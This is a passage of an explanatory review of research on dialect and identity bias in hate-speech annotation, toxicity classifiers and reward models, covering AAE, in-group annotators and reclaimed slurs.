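For the unlabelled collections, Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects. They acknowledge this and say that testing the assumption would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. The false-positive gap does not depend on the assumption, because it compares only tweets that annotators had already judged not to be offensive. The gap is therefore better evidence of a problem in the classifier than the averages are.

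Two of the Davidson dataset's creators reached similar results when they audited it and four other datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied it to tweets by users whose language was mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive. The one trained on the Founta dataset marked 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. All five classifiers showed at least one gap in the same direction. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

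The audit used the same model to identify dialect, so it is not fully independent support. The "-a" form of the n-word was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets, so Davidson and colleagues ran a second comparison using only tweets that contained it.

| Classifier trained on the Davidson dataset | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
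| All tweets: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Only tweets with the n-word ("-a"): hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Only tweets with the n-word ("-a"): offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% |

The classifier gave one of the two negative labels to more than 99% of tweets containing the word, whichever group's language they resembled, though the rate was slightly lower for the Black-aligned tweets. But the word appeared in only about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, so it accounts for only about 2 of the roughly 14 percentage points between the two groups' overall rates of negative labels. A gap also remained when the researchers matched tweets on a different word. Among tweets that contained the b-word, the classifier trained on the Founta dataset marked 7.4% of the Black-aligned ones as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Other words that the researchers had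 not matched may explain some of that difference.

### What happens when annotators know the dialect?

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which annotators judged the same tweets with different information about the author. They chose 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to cover a range of dialects and labels, and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. A control group saw only the tweets. A "dialect priming" group also saw an AI system's estimate of each tweet's dialect, such as African American English, and read instructions explaining that dialect is a clue to race. A "race priming" group saw the tweets with the author's likely race, based on the same estimate.

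Five workers in each group said whether each tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The researchers counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The table gives the results for AAE tweets.

| Information about the author | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Offensive to anyone: mean | Offensive to you: "yes" | Offensive to you: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
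| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of priming significantly reduced the mean for "offensive to anyone", but only race priming significantly reduced it for "offensive to you". Because the tweets were the same, this is the study's best evidence that annotators who see only the text judge AAE more harshly than they would if they knew more.

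The primed workers' instructions also said that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, "are considered harmless in African American English", or harmless when Black people say them. The race-priming instructions included worked examples. In one, a Black author used the n-word to complain about someone who kept calling during a shift, and the example gave the correct answer as not toxic. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may simply have applied the rule they had just read. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the experiment made a descriptive task somewhat more prescriptive.

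Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About 75% of the workers were white, and a reminder that the author was probably Black could have made them more cautious about saying they were offended. This would fit the finding that race priming changed their reports of their own reactions, while dialect priming did not reliably do so. If so, some workers were still offended but did not say so.

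The groups were fairly small, with 110 workers in the control group, 143 in the dialect group and 81 in the race group. Each worker in the race group supplied about 83 judgements on average, so a few unusually tolerant people could have affected the result. The published comparison covers only AAE tweets, so it cannot show whether the instructions made workers more lenient about everything. The experiment also cannot show that primed labels are more accurate, because it had no labels from AAE speakers to compare them with. The racial make-up of the worker pool does not by itself explain the harsher control labels, since *Annotators with Attitudes* found that annotators' beliefs, not their race, predicted how they rated AAE.

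The choice of question affected ratings more than the priming did. In the control group, the mean was 0.22 higher for "offensive to anyone" than for "offensive to you", twice the drop that either kind of priming produced. The same annotators will therefore label many more AAE tweets offensive in a dataset that uses the first question than in one that uses the second.

### AAE in preference data

The reward models used to train AI assistants learn from a different kind of label, an annotator's choice of the better of two replies. Their scores may reflect helpfulness, safety and style together, so a low score for African American English does not necessarily mean that anyone found it offensive.

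*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. One program gave the texts features of AAE grammar, such as leaving out "is", and another respelled words to reflect AAE pronunciation. A reward model was correct if it scored the better reply higher. All 17 did worse on the AAE versions, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

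Some of the errors affected safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred the reply "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers assumed that people's preferences would stay the same after translation, which seems reasonable here but is less certain when the replies differ mainly in tone.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for standard and AAE versions of the same text. All 17 models scored the standard version of a reply higher than its machine translation into AAE, and the differences were mostly moderate to large. The results were mixed for 2,365 texts, mainly tweets, that people had written in AAE and others had translated into standard English. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant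 difference.

The translations may partly explain the contrast. In one, a refusal became "It go against ma values", and in another "the owner of the device" became "deh owner of deh device". In an evaluation by the pronunciation program's developers, AAE speakers rated its output highly for preserving meaning but only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model that penalizes odd spelling would look biased against AAE in this test. The human-written texts avoid that problem, but they are tweets without a prompt, which are unlike anything a reward model normally scores. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on AAE-like text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalize AAE as people write it.

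The likely cause also differs from the one in the Twitter datasets, which contained plenty of AAE that annotators had mostly labelled offensive. Reward models may do worse on AAE mainly because they have seen so little of it. Blodgett and colleagues' model gave the preference datasets that Mire and colleagues could examine average AAE scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE. Public information about the preference datasets' annotators is too limited to show whether their attitudes contributed.

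Adding more AAE to the training data would not necessarily solve the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, and concludes that what models learn from the data matters as well as how much of it there is. The Davidson dataset supports this conclusion, since it contained a lot of AAE and a classifier trained on it still did badly on harmless AAE.

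Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in standard English when the prompt was in AAE. Assistants trained with these models would tend to answer AAE speakers in standard English. But Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The higher scores could reflect a bias against AAE or match what many users want.

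### More recent tests

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) suggests that reward models do not penalise AAE consistently. Yang tested ten of them on reasoning problems in standard English and AAE. The correct answer was identical in both versions, so a model that responded only to meaning would score them the same. Eight of the ten scored one dialect significantly higher, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, logic and planning problems scored higher in AAE, and mathematics problems showed no significant difference. All the effects were small.

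This conflicts with the earlier study less directly than it may seem to, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, whereas Mire and colleagues mostly measured the effect of AAE in the answer. A reward model could score an answer the same when the question is in AAE and still give lower scores to answers in AAE. Reasoning problems also contain little of the vocabulary that annotators of tweets object to.

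Yang tested single words by having the reward models score one-word answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words or parts of words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil" and "wanna", scored higher on average than ones found only in the standard English texts, such as "regardless". None of these is a sensible answer, so the test is weak evidence about real conversations. It is still evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalise a list of dialect words, as the classifiers trained on tweets seem to have done with the n-word.

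Language models can also do the labelling. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models classify the sentiment of texts as positive or negative. The AAE and standard versions of the same text received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and test. These tests measured sentiment rather than offensiveness, and imperfect translation could account for some of the differences. Still, a developer who replaces human annotators with a language model cannot assume that dialect won't affect its labels.

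The developer also can't assume that the remedy Sap and colleagues tried on people, telling them a tweet's dialect, will work on a model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged the traits of people who had written tweets in AAE or standard English. Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in strengthened their bias against AAE for every model and trait. The bias was also stronger when a model compared an AAE tweet with a standard one than when it judged each separately. Preference data also uses side-by-side comparison, although judging someone's character is a different task from choosing the better reply. None of these studies tested the newest models.

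## Do members of a targeted group label text differently from outsiders?

On average, members of a targeted group do label text differently from outsiders, though most of the measured differences are small. In-group annotators may see more harm in attacks on their group, because they recognise hints and threats that outsiders miss. They may also see less harm in the way members of the group talk, because they know its dialect, jokes and reclaimed words. If both are true, the two differences partly cancel out in an average, so a study that reports only the average could find almost no difference even if the groups disagree about many individual posts.

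### Three rater pools and the same 25,500 comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) chose annotators by their own identity, whereas the priming experiment in the previous section gave mostly white annotators information about a tweet's likely author. A company recruited three non-overlapping pools of raters in the United States: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools labelled the same 25,500 comments from news websites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither group.

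Five people from each pool judged how toxic each comment was and whether it contained an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat. A toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The table compares each in-group pool's odds of applying a label with the control pool's odds. The odds are the chance that a pool applies the label divided by the chance that it does not.

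| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1% higher (not significant) | 4% higher |
| Identity attack | 6% higher | 10% higher |
| Insult | 6% lower | 8% higher |
| Profanity | 5% higher | 4% higher |
| Threat | 40% higher | 22% higher |

Most of these gaps would be hard to notice. If the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, odds 4% higher would raise the figure to about 10.4%. The gap for threats is much larger, but few comments contain threats. If the control pool saw a threat in 1% of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 1.4%. The figures also cover all 25,500 comments, many of which had nothing to do with a given pool's identity, so they probably understate any effect of belonging to the group under discussion.

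The pools differed little on average but disagreed more about single comments. The African American and control pools' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools' ratings did so for 12.5%. The in-group pool gave the harsher rating about as often as the milder one. Comments that mentioned an identity made up 71% of these strong disagreements, but only about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were identical.

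Some of this disagreement would occur by chance, because each mean comes from five people, and two panels of five drawn from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point. Comments about race and sexuality may also divide people within each pool more than other comments do. The 12% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often group membership caused strong disagreement.

Among the comments with the widest gaps, raters disagreed in both directions. One reader complained that a news story had failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white." All five African American raters called this toxic, and nobody in the control pool did. Another comment predicted sarcastically that a man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill instead of a terrorist "because he's white." Everyone in the control pool called it toxic, and no African American rater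 did. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal human behaviour.

In these examples, in-group raters were more tolerant of sarcasm about racism and of sympathy for gay people. Tolerating these is quite different from tolerating a reclaimed slur or an AAE idiom, both of which may be rare when strangers argue under a news story. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their sample includes both discussion within communities and comments about them, which are hard to tell apart.

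Recruitment may also have made the pools more alike. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a toxicity test, in which they were shown an explanation after each mistake. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it could still have excluded people with an unusual idea of what counts as toxic. All the raters were between 18 and 35.

### Classifiers trained on each pool's labels

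Goyal and colleagues then trained three classifiers, one on each pool's labels. Each started from BERT, a 2018 language model that newer ones have since replaced. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | News comments | HateCheck | Artificial sentences |
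|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.903 | 0.746 | 0.973 |
| African American | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.972 |
| LGBTQ | 0.869 | 0.792 | 0.987 |
| Perspective | 0.974 | 0.664 | 0.994 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was the best of the three on HateCheck and the worst on news comments, while the one trained on the African American pool's labels did the reverse. These scores are an awkward way to judge in-group labels, because the tests' own labels did not come from in-group pools. A classifier that had learned African American raters' views perfectly would lose points wherever those views differed from the test's labels.

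A second test measured whether a word such as "gay" was enough to make a classifier rate a harmless sentence as toxic. Compared with the control classifier, the one trained on labels from LGBTQ annotators did better on "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly better on "gay". The one trained on labels from African American annotators also did better on "Muslim", but worse on "gay" and "queer". Annotators from one minority group may therefore not help with words about another.

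The group-specific classifiers also rated some comments less toxic than the control classifier did, and others more toxic. A comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to calling gay marriage a sin received a toxicity score of 0.52 from the control classifier and 0.12 from the LGBTQ one. A comment that listed homicide figures by race received 0.18 from the control classifier and 0.39 from the African American one. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments on which the classifiers differed most, so they are not typical.

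### Do insiders see more harm in attacks?

Sap and colleagues tested this more cleanly in the first of their two studies, by having 641 annotators in the United States all rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE, and five were neither but contained swear words. The anti-Black posts contained no slurs. One read "Where is white history month?", and in another, the writer said they didn't like Black doctors.

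Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider small. Both groups found the posts very offensive, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

The second study was more like a typical labelling project, with more posts and fewer annotators than the first. It collected ratings of 571 posts from 173 people, with two Black, two white liberal and two white conservative annotators for each post. Black and white annotators' ratings did not differ significantly for any type of post. But only about 35 of the annotators were Black, so the study could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in the first study.

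Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, looked at many more groups. They used a public collection of about 136,000 hate speech labels from more than 8,000 annotators, which describes both the annotators and the people each post targeted. For each of 29 characteristics, such as being Muslim or over a certain age, they compared how annotators with and without that characteristic labeled posts aimed at people who had it.

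The two sets of labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29 characteristics. In-group annotators saw more hate for ten of these and less for six. That leans towards greater in-group sensitivity, but if both directions were equally likely, in-group annotators would still see more hate in at least ten of 16 cases nearly a quarter of the time. Most of the differences were also mild, with the more sensitive group giving the harsher label in no more than about 62% of disagreements. The differences were larger for transgender people, older people and Mormons.

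Other comparisons also found in-group members more alert to racism. In *Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024), white participants rated anti-immigrant tweets as less racist, on average, than Black and Latino participants did. Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white annotators rated tweets differently, particularly tweets about subjects such as police brutality or antiracist politics. Goyal and colleagues note that this dataset was relatively small. The "non-white" group also includes people whom a given tweet does not target, so the study only roughly compares insiders with outsiders.

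One possible reason for the difference is that group members know more about past racism. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, a study published in Psychological Science, white students perceived less racism than Black students, both in single incidents and in society at large. They were also worse at telling true statements about past racism from false ones, which statistically accounted for part of the gap in perception. The white students came from one Midwestern university and the Black students from two historically Black universities, where they may have been taught more about this history. The result suggests that outsiders could learn some of what makes in-group annotators more alert to racism.

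A more recent dataset, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), shows the opposite pattern for several groups. It contains ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three in-group and three out-group annotators for each post. The in-group and out-group verdicts differed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Posts about Asian people were the only ones that outsiders clearly rated lower. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders saw harm that insiders did not about as often as the reverse.

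This conflicts with the earlier results less than it seems to. The annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so the outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions and may have guessed too high out of caution. Only about 40% of the posts counted as toxic, and the study's main figures do not separate attacks from harmless remarks. Outsiders could therefore be too quick to flag a harmless mention of Black people and still miss a veiled insult. The posts were also machine-written, taken from a collection of statements about minorities called Toxigen.

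The studies support a modest version of the claim for racist content and threats, but not a general rule that any group is the most sensitive judge of attacks on itself.

### Do insiders see less harm in their group's own speech?

The direct evidence does not show that Black and white annotators rate AAE posts differently. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the five AAE posts (d = 0.14), although the researchers had expected white annotators to find them more offensive. The second study used 270 AAE posts, some of them vulgar, and again found no significant difference by race.

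Knowing the dialect may still affect how people label posts. The studies recorded annotators' race but not whether they spoke AAE, and Sap and colleagues point out that Black people's views of the dialect vary. The posts in the first study also contained no vulgar words, so they lacked the expressions that outsiders are most likely to misread. A better test would compare fluent AAE speakers with people who don't know the dialect, using posts that contain words such as "ass" in the ways Spears describes.

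In the second study, more conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts containing the "-a" form of the n-word (coefficient 0.47) as for AAE posts in general (0.21). Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators may treat any mention of race as racist. Annotators who consider the word racist whoever uses it would also rate these posts as racist, and that view is not confined to outsiders or conservatives, as the philosophers' dispute over reclamation shows.

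Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores for the 571 posts, obtained in October 2021, with the ratings of different groups of annotators. For AAE posts, the scores correlated slightly more with white annotators' racism ratings than with Black annotators' (a difference of 0.08), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The scores were clearly closer to women's ratings than to men's (a difference of 0.22), and closer to the ratings of people who believed more strongly in correct English (0.14).

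For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored above average on a scale of racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored below average (p = 0.056). Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot. They tested ten characteristics on several types of post, so some borderline results would be likely by chance. There are also newer moderation systems than the one they tested. The results are a reason to check whose judgement a system reproduces, but they are too weak to establish that Perspective shared the views of white annotators.

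The evidence for this second kind of difference therefore comes mainly from cases like the sarcastic comments that Goyal and colleagues describe and from the African American pool's lower odds of labeling a comment an insult. One would expect the difference to be largest for reclaimed slurs, but none of these studies isolates friendly uses of them.

### Beliefs predict labels better than race does

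In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators also answered questions about their beliefs. One set came from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures how much people agree with statements such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." Annotators with more racist beliefs by this measure tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57).

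The gap between Black and white annotators, converted from Cohen's d to a correlation, is about 0.10 in this sample and would be about 0.15 if the two groups were equal in size. Race therefore accounts for about 1% to 2% of the variation in annotators' average offensiveness ratings of these posts, compared with about 26% for scores on the scale.

Several other beliefs and traits also predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts better than race did.

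| Annotators who... | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts offensive |
|---|---|
| believe hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
| value altruism | 0.38 |
| are politically conservative | −0.37 |
| value the freedom to say offensive things | −0.39 |
| hold racist beliefs | −0.51 |

These figures cannot be added up, because conservatism and the racist beliefs scale were strongly correlated (0.70). Part of the strongest result is also almost guaranteed, because the scale and one of the five posts express similar views. The scale measures agreement that minorities have gained more than they deserve, and the post implies that they receive government benefits because of their race. People who agree with the scale's statements would naturally find such a post less offensive. The link between the scale and offensiveness ratings might be weaker for crude abuse.

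The same beliefs barely predicted ratings of AAE. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the five AAE posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No belief or trait significantly predicted how offensive annotators found these posts. Screening out annotators with racist beliefs would therefore change the labels for anti-Black posts far more than those for ordinary AAE.

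People's ideas about the targeted group also matter. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, women and African Americans, for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 posts about these groups from the social network Gab. The researchers had chosen posts on which trained annotators disagreed.

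Participants rated each group's intelligence on a scale of 1 to 8, and for every extra point they gave a group, they labelled 3% more posts about it as hate speech. Someone who gave a group the top score would label about 23% more posts about it as hateful than someone who gave it the lowest. Ratings of a group's warmth had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook attacks on groups they regard as incompetent.

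Trained annotators followed a different pattern in a study of 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 research assistants. The researchers had no record of the assistants' own stereotypes, so they estimated how closely each group's name is associated with words for competence in English text. The assistants were less likely to label a post as hateful if it mentioned a group with a stronger association. The researchers think the assistants had learned to look for attacks on the groups that people usually target. The assistants still disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with a weak association. A classifier trained on their labels also made more mistakes about those groups, both flagging harmless posts and missing hateful ones. Since posts about different groups also differ in subject and tone, stereotypes may not cause all these errors.

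Davani and colleagues compared annotators by their opinion of a group rather than by membership in it, so their analysis treats a member with a low opinion of the group the same as an outsider with one. This is a reason not to assume that membership guarantees sensitivity. Traits with no obvious link to any group can also matter. Sang and Stanton (2021) found in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* that age and personality were related to how 170 annotators judged a hate speech example.

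### How much of the variation do demographics explain?

If belonging to a group strongly shaped how people label text, knowing who annotators were would help predict their labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) tested this on ten datasets of subjective labels and found that annotators' recorded characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation, after allowing for differences between texts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variation in a set of sexism labels to the tweets themselves. Demographics accounted for at most the other 8%, which also included unexplained error.

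The percentage of variation explained by group membership depends partly on how many annotators belong to the group, so it can be low even when the group's ratings differ greatly from everyone else's. If 5% of annotators belong to a group whose members rate posts one standard deviation higher than everyone else does, group membership explains only about 4.5% of the variation. That gap is more than three times the one between Black and white annotators on anti-Black posts. The sexism study may be a real example. Demographics accounted for little of the overall variation, but Black annotators had an odds ratio of 5.5 in the study's model, which is a very large difference.

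Annotators also differ for reasons unrelated to their group. Some are harsh about everything, and others are lenient. If a dataset has only a few Black annotators and two of them happen to be harsh, Black annotators as a group will look harsh too.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 points higher than the comparison group's, and white annotators' were 0.10 points lower, a gap of 0.29 points between the two. Both differences from the comparison group were statistically significant. But the analysis accounted only for differences between comments, not between individual annotators, so it treated each person's 50 or so ratings as independent evidence about that person's group.

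Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the analysis with a separate baseline for each annotator. The estimate for Black annotators hardly changed, at between 0.18 and 0.19 points, but its uncertainty became roughly three and a half times as large, so it was no longer significant (p = 0.24). Black annotators may well find such comments more offensive, and 0.18 is still the best estimate of the difference, but the data came from too few people to rule out that the researchers had happened to recruit some individuals who rate harshly.

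Maurer and colleagues then added features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words, to their model. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect of its own in the Reddit data or in a filtered portion of the collection that Giorgi and colleagues used. Most of the clear effects came from the texts, but a few depended on the combination of annotator and text. For instance, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Annotators' attitudes had a strong influence across the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues examined, but the patterns varied considerably between datasets.

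Their method is designed to shrink small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it would tend to discard a modest but real difference between racial groups. It also tests whether a characteristic has an effect of its own, for example whether Muslim annotators see more hate in posts of every kind, while Giorgi and colleagues tested whether they see more hate in posts about Muslims. However, Giorgi and colleagues did not give each annotator a baseline, and some of their 16 significant differences might disappear if they had.

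*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found more evidence of group differences. It tested whether annotators' characteristics could explain polarisation, in which the labels for a text split into opposing camps. Ethnicity and gender did so consistently in toxicity and hate speech data, even when few annotators belonged to some of the groups. This is compatible with what Maurer and colleagues found. If Black annotators rate one comment higher than white annotators do and another one lower, as in the examples from Goyal and colleagues, the two differences cancel out in an average over all comments, but the labels for each comment are still split.

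Even a reliable average difference between groups is a poor guide to an individual's ratings. In Martinez's study of anti-immigrant tweets, 306 participants rated every tweet three times, which distinguished lasting disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's ratings. Dolan (2025) reports in *Is psychology getting race wrong?* that participants of the same race disagreed with each other as much as the whole sample did, and that a second sample of 301 people gave the same result. Political ideology and beliefs about racial inequality explained part of the disagreement. Participants also ranked the tweets in different orders, so two people with the same average rating could object to different tweets.

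Adding one Black annotator to a labelling panel adds one person's view of a post. That person can't represent Black people as a group, whose average judgement may differ slightly from that of other groups. To learn how a group sees a post, a project needs several members of that group to judge it.

### Can a language model stand in for a missing group?

Recruiting several members of every group is expensive, so a developer might hope to simulate them with a language model. Giorgi and colleagues tested this by giving a model each annotator's recorded characteristics, such as age, race and religion, and having it label the same posts as if it were that person. They then repeated their comparisons on the model's 136,000 labels.

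Assigning the model different roles made little difference to its labels. Human annotators' labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of an annotator characteristic and a target characteristic, while the model's differed in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the size and direction of the model's differences had almost no relation to the humans' (a correlation of −0.1). Some of the model's differences looked more like stereotypes. For example, it labeled less text as hateful toward bisexual people when given the role of a Christian. Three other models did no better at reproducing the human pattern. All four were small models that much newer ones have since surpassed, but a developer who wanted to replace in-group annotators with a newer model would first need labels from real members of the group to check it against.

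## Do members of a group agree with each other about reclaimed slurs?

Members of a group often disagree about reclaimed slurs, although studies differ widely on how much. Six gender-queer annotators who worked from a written definition of harm gave the same answer about most posts. When 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators relied on their own judgement, members of each group agreed with each other only a little more often than chance, and on some questions no more often than chance. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how the researchers chose the posts and worded the question.

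### Two studies that asked only insiders

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn and colleagues built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex from tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that a toxicity classifier had rated highly toxic but that seemed to use a slur without contempt. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", and filled the blanks with eight LGBTQ+ slurs, including "queer" and the f-word. Two of the six annotators judged each resulting post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not. They could answer harmful, not harmful or uncertain.

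Chance and colleagues used 100 real posts for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They chose some that the same classifier rated highly toxic and some that it rated harmless. Six Black annotators labelled the n-word posts, six LGBTQIA+ annotators the f-word posts and nine women the b-word posts.

| | Dorn and colleagues | Chance and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 109 templates filled with eight slurs | 300 real posts |
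| Annotators per post | 2 | 6 or 9 |
| Question | Is the post harmful, by a written definition? | Would you want a moderation model to report it as hate speech? |
| "Yes" for an in-group author | 15.5% of posts | 32.3% of answers |
| "Yes" for an out-group author | 82.4% of posts | 55.8% of answers |
| Agreement, in-group author | Kappa 0.80 | Alpha 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Agreement, out-group author | Kappa 0.60 | Alpha −0.06 to 0.25 |

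Chance and colleagues also asked annotators about the kind of reclamation, the slur's target and the context, and whether the use was derogatory. The highest alpha was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. The annotators agreed even less about whether a slur was reclaimed. Even after the researchers merged pride and insular reclamation into one category, alpha was only 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

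The answers about reporting differ between the slurs. The last two columns of the table are estimates of how often two annotators would give the same answer, calculated from alpha and the reporting rates.

| Slur | Report, in-group author | Report, out-group author | Alpha, in-group | Alpha, out-group | Same answer, in-group | Same answer, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 28.8% | 56.5% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 66% | 63% |
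| B-word | 40.7% | 56.3% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 61% | 63% |
| N-word | 24.2% | 54.3% | 0.17 | −0.06 | 70% | 47% |

Two Black annotators would have agreed about an n-word post slightly less often than chance if an outsider had written it. Careless labelling could reduce agreement to chance, but conflicting blanket rules can reduce it further. Suppose three of the six annotators want every n-word post by an outsider reported, and the other three want none reported. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of annotators then agree on any post, and alpha is about −0.2, although each annotator is perfectly consistent. Reporting rates for individual annotators would show whether something like this happened.

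### A definition that already separates insiders from outsiders

Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a definition of harm with eleven criteria. Nine apply only to out-group authors, including using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and spreading negative stereotypes. The other two, causing someone reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, apply to everyone. An annotator who followed the definition literally would label almost any post by an in-group author as not harmful.

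The researchers split the definition this way on purpose, because a speaker's identity influences whether a slur is derogatory. So the gap between 15.5% and 82.4% isn't independent evidence of that influence, because it partly reflects that the annotators followed their instructions.

The definition only partly explains the gap. An outsider's post counts as harmful only if it meets one of the criteria, and the researchers had chosen the templates because they seemed non-derogatory. An annotator who applied the criteria literally could have judged many of the posts harmless, whoever wrote them. The annotators apparently thought that outsiders who used a slur in such sentences usually meant it pejoratively.

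Chance and colleagues gave annotators no definition of hate speech and no training. They explained terms such as "derogatory", but asked annotators to label the posts from their own lived experience. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, so high agreement in QueerReclaimLex may reflect a shared rule more than a shared opinion.

The agreement scores are also hard to compare. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 posts that one annotator had called harmful and the other not harmful. They report kappa before mentioning the removal, but don't say whether they calculated it before or after. Raw agreement was 83% for in-group authors and 69.5% for out-group authors, and the published kappas were 0.80 and 0.60. These kappas are higher than the raw agreement would ordinarily give. Even if annotators had used the three answers equally often, ordinary kappas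 would be only about 0.75 and 0.54, and favouring one answer would lower them further. The researchers may have given partial credit when one annotator was uncertain, or calculated kappa on only some of the posts.

Removing posts could not have created the gap between in-group and out-group authors. The templates and slurs allow 872 combinations, and the final data contain 752 labels for in-group authors and 641 for out-group authors. If the published percentages refer to these labels, and every missing label had narrowed the gap, the percentages would be about 27% for in-group authors and 61% for out-group authors. That would halve the gap to about 34 percentage points.

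The choice of posts also matters. Dorn and colleagues looked for non-derogatory uses, but for the posts Chance and colleagues selected, annotators judged the slur derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. People tend to want an openly hostile post reported whoever wrote it, so their answers differ less between the two suppositions about the author. Annotators may also be quicker to call a post "harmful" than to say it should be reported as hate speech.

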